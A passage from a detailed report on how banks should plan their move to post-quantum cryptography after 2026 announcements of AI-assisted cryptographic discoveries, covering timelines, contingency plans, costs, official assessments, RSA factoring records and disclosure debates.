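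The 33 months for payment signing consist of 9 months waiting for new HSMs, 6 for the bank's own tests, 12 for a trial with the network's other members, and 6 running both schemes. Hiring enough engineers to halve the bank's own testing time would save three months. How soon the bank can meet the Bank of England's "as soon as possible" for this system therefore depends mainly on other organisations.

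The bank would finish replacing its payment-signing cryptography at the end of September 2029, 15 months before the NCSC's target for the highest-priority work. Cards would take until the end of 2031. The bank could defend that later date because the card payments it approves online rely on symmetric encryption, and public-key cryptography mainly protects the offline checks between card and terminal.

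### If a scheme fails overnight

Suppose someone publishes a practical attack on RSA in June 2028, when the invented bank is halfway through its work on payments. That evening, the bank would need the kind of contingency plan the PRA asked for.

Estonia faced a similar problem at the end of August 2017, when researchers told its government that the chips in about 750,000 national identity cards generated weak RSA keys. Estonians use the cards to sign contracts and log in to their banks. It made little difference to cardholders that the fault was in the chips and not in RSA itself.

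The government kept the cards working for two months while engineers prepared an update, then suspended the old certificates in early November. The cards' chips also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, so people could install new keys over the internet instead of waiting for a new card. People who had signed up for a separate phone-based identity could keep using it.

Estonia had two months before it suspended the certificates, and a bank might have an evening. It should settle several things in advance.

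Someone at the bank must have the authority to suspend a service at any hour, and that person needs a deputy. The bank should also agree on what would justify a suspension. A warning from the NCSC that a scheme is unsafe would be enough, as would an attack that outside cryptographers have reproduced. A blog post about rumours, like Scott Aaronson's in November, might justify a meeting but not halting payments.

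Halting all services would protect the bank but could do great harm to everyone else. BIS cites simulations by researchers at the New York Fed in which trouble at a single large participant left other banks short of money to make their own payments. A bank could keep cash machines and online card payments running, since they rely mostly on symmetric keys. It might block website payments to new recipients and confirm large transfers by phone.

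If a bank's old signatures can no longer be trusted, it can't use them to prove that a new key is its own. It has to confirm the key another way, such as by courier or in person. Replacing many keys quickly is also difficult. In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found a mistake in its checks and gave customers 24 hours to replace more than 83,000 certificates. Some couldn't meet the deadline, and one, a company that handles health-benefit payments, went to court for more time.

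**What to use instead.** If only RSA has failed, elliptic-curve cryptography may still be safe. If both have failed, large banks could protect payment messages with symmetric keys exchanged beforehand. Twenty banks would need 190 keys, one for each pair, which is manageable. The method doesn't work for millions of people opening a website, although customers' card readers and some of their apps already contain symmetric keys that could help.

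A bank should also rehearse its response to a cryptographic failure. The Bank of England planned an exercise in December 2026 to test how the authorities would respond to several AI-enabled cyber incidents at once, according to *HSBC Puts Entire Tech Workforce on Cyber Defence Duty* (Quinn, 2026). A cryptographic failure would involve many of the same people.

### Cryptographic agility

Estonia could recover quickly because its cards already supported a second cryptographic scheme. T2 lacks this flexibility, called cryptographic agility, because its checking software accepts only one scheme.

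Agility means that programs call a central service to sign data instead of each containing its own RSA code, so an engineer can change the scheme in one place. It also means leaving room for longer signatures and replacing certificates automatically. Banks need that automation anyway, because the maximum life of a public web certificate is due to fall from 200 days to 47 by March 2029, and renewing thousands of them by hand every few weeks would be impractical.

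The same work speeds up both migration and recovery from a sudden failure. It also prepares a bank in case the replacement algorithms turn out to be weak. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which relies on a different kind of mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM. A bank that has built ML-KEM into 300 separate systems would have to change all of them again to use HQC.

Agility also creates risk, because every extra scheme a system accepts gives an attacker another one to try. A bank should therefore keep its spare schemes ready but switched off. It could test a system's agility most simply by swapping the scheme in a test environment and timing the change.

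### What will it cost?

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expects the upgrade to cost British banks between $625 million and $1.2 billion, and banks worldwide up to $25 billion, CFi.CN reported on 5 December. The report doesn't explain how BCG reached these numbers, so it's unclear which banks and how many years they cover, or whether they include equipment that banks would have replaced anyway.

Other evidence supports the general scale but not the exact figures. Quinn, summarising the Financial Times, describes a "multibillion-dollar" bill for banks. In 2024 the White House estimated that migration would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. A worldwide figure of $25 billion for banks doesn't look absurd next to that estimate.

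BCG's estimate for Britain may be too low. In 2018, a botched platform change cost TSB, a medium-sized bank, about £330 million (roughly $440 million at the time). That's more than a third of BCG's upper estimate for the whole country. If even one large bank gets its migration badly wrong, the total could easily exceed that upper estimate.

BCG also has an interest in the subject, because it sells advice on cybersecurity and gains when clients believe that the job is large and urgent. Its *How Quantum Computing Will Upend Cybersecurity* (2025) tells business leaders to start as soon as possible to avoid escalating costs. That advice is reasonable, and the NCSC gives much the same, but a bank setting a budget would do better to estimate the cost from its own inventory.

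### HSBC's response

In an internal memo that Sky News saw, HSBC's chief information officer, Stuart Riley, wrote that the bank was "redirecting all technology effort for the remainder of the year" to cyber-resilience. Quinn reports that the bank would suspend non-mandatory technology changes as a precaution. EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision.

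The HSBC memo, as quoted, concerns cyber-resilience in general, which includes fixing software flaws, although some accounts imply that the bank had put every engineer to work on encryption. There was good reason to fix those flaws too, because the NCSC had just warned that AI models were becoming much better at breaking into networks. Mandatory changes would also continue, so "all" is probably an exaggeration.

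The order also covered only about four weeks, including Christmas, when many banks avoid changing their systems. That is enough time to fix urgent flaws and perhaps start an inventory, but not to migrate a payment system. HSBC already had some experience, though, having tested quantum-safe cryptography for payments with PayPal by 2024.

Lloyds was calmer. Its chief executive, Charlie Nunn, told Reuters that the bank had not identified any immediate security concerns from recent advances in AI-assisted mathematics. The two banks may not disagree much, since HSBC was responding to a wider set of threats, and a bank that sees no immediate danger can still decide to postpone its other projects in December.

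## How near is the danger?

Lloyds sees no immediate danger, and British and American officials said the same that week. But those officials also want organisations to replace their cryptography faster. Few people have seen the findings behind that advice, so each bank has to decide for itself how quickly it needs to act.

### What the officials assessed

Officials gave opinions both on Anthropic's published work on lattices and on findings that AI companies had disclosed privately.

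The NCSC assessed the published work on 1 December and said that a practical attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer", Woollacott reported. That assessment applies to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the replacement schemes, but not to RSA or elliptic curves.

NIST's statement of confidence on 3 December is just as narrow. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the statement doesn't seem to address the private findings. A bank shouldn't take it as assurance that its existing encryption is safe, especially since NIST also said it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old standards.

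The private findings lay behind two American announcements on 2 December. In the first, the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems, the government's classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their migration. The advice was not addressed to banks. The accompanying guidance tells operators to remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that it does not describe them as broken or weakened. None of those methods is currently approved for such networks anyway.

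In the second announcement, which was for everyone, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies' discoveries affect some cryptography now in use but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Read strictly, that rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It is consistent with a danger to a few systems today, or to everybody in five years.

Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC was less guarded the next day, and his comments are the most directly useful to banks of any official's so far. He said "there is no immediate threat". According to Martin, he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security", and said the public should not worry about their bank accounts.

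Also on 3 December, the office of the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain agreed with the NSA that the advances pose a significant threat to encryption. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post paraphrased the office as saying the risk was "not immediate or widespread", but the spokesperson's quoted words have "and" instead of "or", as in the American statement.

These reassurances are less independent than they look. The American agencies consulted the AI companies before reaching their view, and the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner. The companies then gave the same assurance on 5 December. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, Johnson (2026) took their statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent. Whitehouse called the discovery "valid", which is some comfort because it suggests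 that government mathematicians have checked it and know roughly what it can do.

### Why "act immediately" fits with "no immediate threat"

Banks may need to act urgently even if nobody can carry out an attack soon, because defences can take a long time to prepare. If an attack is ten years away and the defence takes nine years to prepare, a bank faces no immediate threat but can wait only a year before starting.

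The NSA's instructions fit this reading, because they describe work that takes months or years. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) describes six steps, starting with an inventory. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the agency also wants operators to deal with equipment they can't update and to move to the current version of TLS.

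American officials have ordered faster action when they thought an attack was under way. In January 2024, hackers were breaking into government networks through remote-access products made by Ivanti, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave civilian federal agencies about 48 hours to disconnect the products. No agency has publicly ordered anything similar for RSA or elliptic curves.

There are two reasons to start now even if the attack is years away. First, a device bought with old cryptography may stay in service for a decade, which is why new purchases for America's national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Second, an attacker can store today's traffic and decrypt it later. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose.

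Britain's advice varies by organisation. The NCSC asked for "urgent action" in line with its existing timelines. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, wanted organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complex technology to speed up, and recommended "a measured approach" for most others. A large bank meets all three criteria for speeding up. Whitehouse said the timelines "aren't optional", and that some people had treated them as more optional than the NCSC intended.

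### What the RSA records show

The public can track one part of the danger, because researchers compete to factor a published list of RSA numbers and announce their results. The table shows some of the main records.

| Date | Length of the number factored |
|---|---|
| August 1999 | 512 bits |
| December 2009 | 768 bits |
| February 2020 | 829 bits |
| 3 September 2026 | 862 bits |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 bits |

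The 2020 record took about 2,700 core-years, the work of one processor core running for 2,700 years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that people working with AI coding agents set both September records. Eric Lu of the company Cognition set the first, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the second. The record rose by 67 bits in September, compared with 61 bits in the ten years to 2020. Some of the jump was probably overdue, since computers had improved a lot in the six years without a new record.

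Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. The usual formula for estimating the work of factoring supports his claim, because it implies that a 1,024-bit number takes only about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. Faisal reports that Google DeepMind said on 6 November that AI agents working under human experts had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA. The weaknesses do not affect 2,048-bit keys.

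A bank should therefore treat any 1,024-bit key as unsafe. Certificate authorities stopped issuing such keys for public websites more than a decade ago, but a bank that inventories its keys may still find some in old devices and private links between companies. It doesn't have to wait for post-quantum cryptography to replace them, because moving to a longer RSA key is a routine change where the equipment allows it.

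By the same formula, factoring the 2,048-bit keys in common use takes roughly a billion times as much work as factoring 1,024-bit keys. A fleet that could factor a 1,024-bit number in a week would need about 20 million years for a 2,048-bit one. A few more records like September's would make almost no difference to that time.

But the formula assumes that attackers use the best publicly known method. A better method could suddenly make it irrelevant, and nobody could predict that from the records, because they measure how far people have got with known methods and include only what people choose to publish. The records show that 2,048-bit keys are safe from the methods used to set the September records, but not whether any unpublished finding affects RSA.

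In its guidance, the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that can't yet move. The agency has asked for at least 3,072 bits on its most sensitive systems for about ten years, so the suggestion isn't a sign of new danger to 2,048-bit keys.

### How long must the data stay secret?

Planners often use an inequality from the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years migration takes, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

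Suppose a bank's data must stay secret for 10 years, moving to new encryption takes 5 years, and attackers can break the old encryption from year 12. The bank sends its last data under the old system at the end of year 5, and that data must stay secret until year 15. An attacker who stored it can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for 3 years (10 + 5 − 12).

| Data sent at the end of | Must stay secret until | Exposed for |
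|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Year 11 | Not exposed |
| Year 2 | Year 12 | Not exposed |
| Year 3 | Year 13 | 1 year |
| Year 4 | Year 14 | 2 years |
| Year 5 | Year 15 | 3 years |

The bank would have to finish in two years to avoid all exposure. It can still reduce its exposure by moving its most sensitive connections first, since each connection has its own *y*.

Faster migration protects only data that hasn't been sent yet. If a life insurer must keep medical records secret for 50 years and its current encryption is broken in year 12, the records it sends today will be exposed for the remaining 38 years, however fast it migrates.

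The sum overstates exposure if the break comes before migration ends. With a break in year 3, it gives 10 + 5 − 3 = 12 years of exposure for data that needs only 10 years of secrecy. An attacker could immediately read anything sent under the old system after year 3, so this data would be exposed for all 10 years.

The inequality's weak point is *z*, which nobody knows and which depends on the attacker. If Whitehouse is right that only states could exploit the new discovery, *z* may be short for a bank's government clients and much longer for the customer who paid her builder £200. The inequality also assumes that someone stored the data.

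Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. He was probably counting key agreement between browsers and large websites, so the figure is weak evidence that banks have protected their private links or signatures.

### Why signatures follow a different rule

A signature has to be hard to forge only while somebody still relies on it, so *x* mostly doesn't matter. The bank is safe if it stops accepting old signatures before they can be forged, which means *y* must be less than *z*. With the same figures, the bank finishes in year 5, with 7 years to spare.

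If the break comes in year 3, however, attackers have two years to forge payment instructions. Stolen data leaks gradually and may never hurt anyone, but a forged instruction can move money the same day. A bank that expects a quantum computer in the late 2030s can reasonably put key agreement first, while one that fears a sudden discovery has more reason to hurry with signatures.

A break in the old signature scheme can harm a bank until its last device stops trusting the old key. A cash machine bought in year 4 might accept software updates signed with the old scheme until year 14. If the break comes in year 12, an attacker has two years to forge updates for that machine, even though the bank finished its main migration long before.

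Matishak and Martin report that an executive order in June 2026 told US federal agencies to move key agreement on their most important systems by 2030, signatures by 2031, and everything else by 2035. This conflicts with Otto, who gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition.

### The case for haste

Big technology projects tend to run late. According to Faisal, the University College London computer scientist Steven Murdoch told the Guardian that the move to quantum-resistant encryption would probably miss even its target of about 2032. Worldpay's trouble with SHA-1 supports his view. In the example above, if migration took 8 years instead of 5, the longest exposure would rise from 3 years to 6.

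Tighter deadlines might not help, though, because much of the pace depends on suppliers and payment networks. Murdoch's prediction is a better argument for starting early and pressing suppliers than for shortening the final stages.

AI is also improving. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton called the news a "watershed moment" and expected AI to find faster, more sophisticated and more frequent attacks. The same progress could help banks defend themselves by making it cheaper to find and rewrite old code in 2029 than in 2027. But a bank that waits for better tools will keep sending data that an attacker can store, and someone may find a way to break the encryption before those tools are available.

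People who know more than the public are urging speed. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal". Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian reports that Joyce considers migration a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Prince has more recent information, but Joyce has long experience of how the NSA writes its warnings. They disagree more about tone than about what to do, because migration would need funding even as a strategic priority.

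### The case against haste

Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey thought encryption was unlikely to collapse suddenly, but he also told the Guardian that banks and governments "need to be agile" in replacing their systems. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

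Woodward spoke before the American agencies and the NCSC confirmed a discovery, but their assessments agree with him about the near future. The absence of public evidence is less reassuring, because outside experts wouldn't expect to see any if governments are keeping a discovery secret.

Soghoian fears something like the preparations for the year 2000, when engineers had to correct dates in old software, but without the years of planning and testing. He expects a hurried migration to cost much more and knock important systems offline, and he cites a recent outage at the US aviation regulator as a warning about network changes.

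Security updates carry the same risk. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, when it sent a faulty update to its customers all at once. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some banks had trouble too.

A bank can hurry the work that doesn't touch live payments and so can't cause an outage, such as making an inventory, writing dates into suppliers' contracts and trying new schemes on a test system. The final switch needs to be slower and reversible. NIST asked organisations to act "with both urgency and care", which a bank can do by preparing quickly and switching carefully.

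The most awkward objection, and a reasonable one, is that banks would spend years moving to replacement schemes that experts have just begun to doubt. Anthropic's result concerns a problem underlying these schemes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as Anthropic's findings. Some of its members had seen the results two weeks earlier. The group found that the new attack currently needs vastly more computation than older attacks on the same schemes, which were already far from practical. Anthropic also reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. A bank that delays moving to lattice cryptography for fear of the new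 attack would keep using RSA and elliptic curves, which are weaker against a quantum computer.

The group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and says the key question is whether the improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. It recommends that organisations use the highest security level each system can support, along with hybrids and agile designs. It also wants standards bodies to approve more schemes based on other kinds of mathematics. The worry about lattices is therefore a reason for banks to migrate in a way they can later revise, but it does not justify staying with RSA.

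### Acting on a warning without the evidence

Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that the warnings could have several causes, including a better attack using ordinary computers, a better attack using quantum computers, or progress in building quantum computers. He saw nothing public that made any of these more likely. Any of them would justify moving to post-quantum cryptography, and the tone of the official statements suggested to him that people with full information still trust it.

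A bank can therefore plan its migration without knowing the undisclosed details of the discovery, but it can't determine how fast it must move. Outsiders have published guesses about which algorithms are affected, but a bank that reorders its whole migration around a guess may neglect the systems that matter most. Ranking systems by the harm their failure would cause works whichever guess is right.

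In August 2015 the NSA announced, with little explanation, that it would move to quantum-resistant algorithms. Some cryptographers wondered whether it knew of a secret breakthrough, but in the eleven years since, nobody has publicly shown that it did. Edoardo Persichetti of Florida Atlantic University called the agency's latest warning "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026). This warning has stronger support than the 2015 announcement because officials have said outright that a discovery exists.

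A bank may also doubt the NSA's motives, since the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, and its record is mixed. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher called DES with the NSA's involvement, and neither explained some of the numbers inside it. Critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new kind of attack, which DES resisted unusually well. An IBM designer later confirmed that his team had known about the attack and had kept it secret after talking to the NSA. But the agency had also favoured a short key for DES, and in 1998 a machine costing about $250,000 found a DES key in less than three days.

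This time a bank doesn't have to trust the NSA much, because the agency recommends schemes that cryptographers around the world have spent years attacking in public. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA's new guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged. The bank still has to trust officials about timing. Large banks could ask the NCSC for a private briefing, and Cloudflare's experience shows that companies sometimes get one.

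The secrecy also has drawbacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Whether to slow research had become a practical question because the NSA had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography.

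Recent events support her. OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs of the same famous conjecture on the same day, so if one lab keeps a discovery secret, another may soon make it too. A pause by two American companies would not stop a foreign lab from finding the weakness, and defenders would know less about it when that happened. But publishing a working attack before banks can replace the affected scheme would give it to criminals, who, if Whitehouse is right, can't exploit the discovery now.

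Careful disclosure can avoid both problems. Anthropic gave its lattice results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later, so banks could read an independent assessment the day the results came out. If a finding were more dangerous, a lab could keep the method secret for longer while letting outside experts confirm how serious it was. The review group also wants AI labs to report failed attacks, including which systems resisted and how much effort went into trying to break them. A bank choosing between two schemes would learn a lot if it knew that a leading AI model had spent months trying and failing to break one of them.
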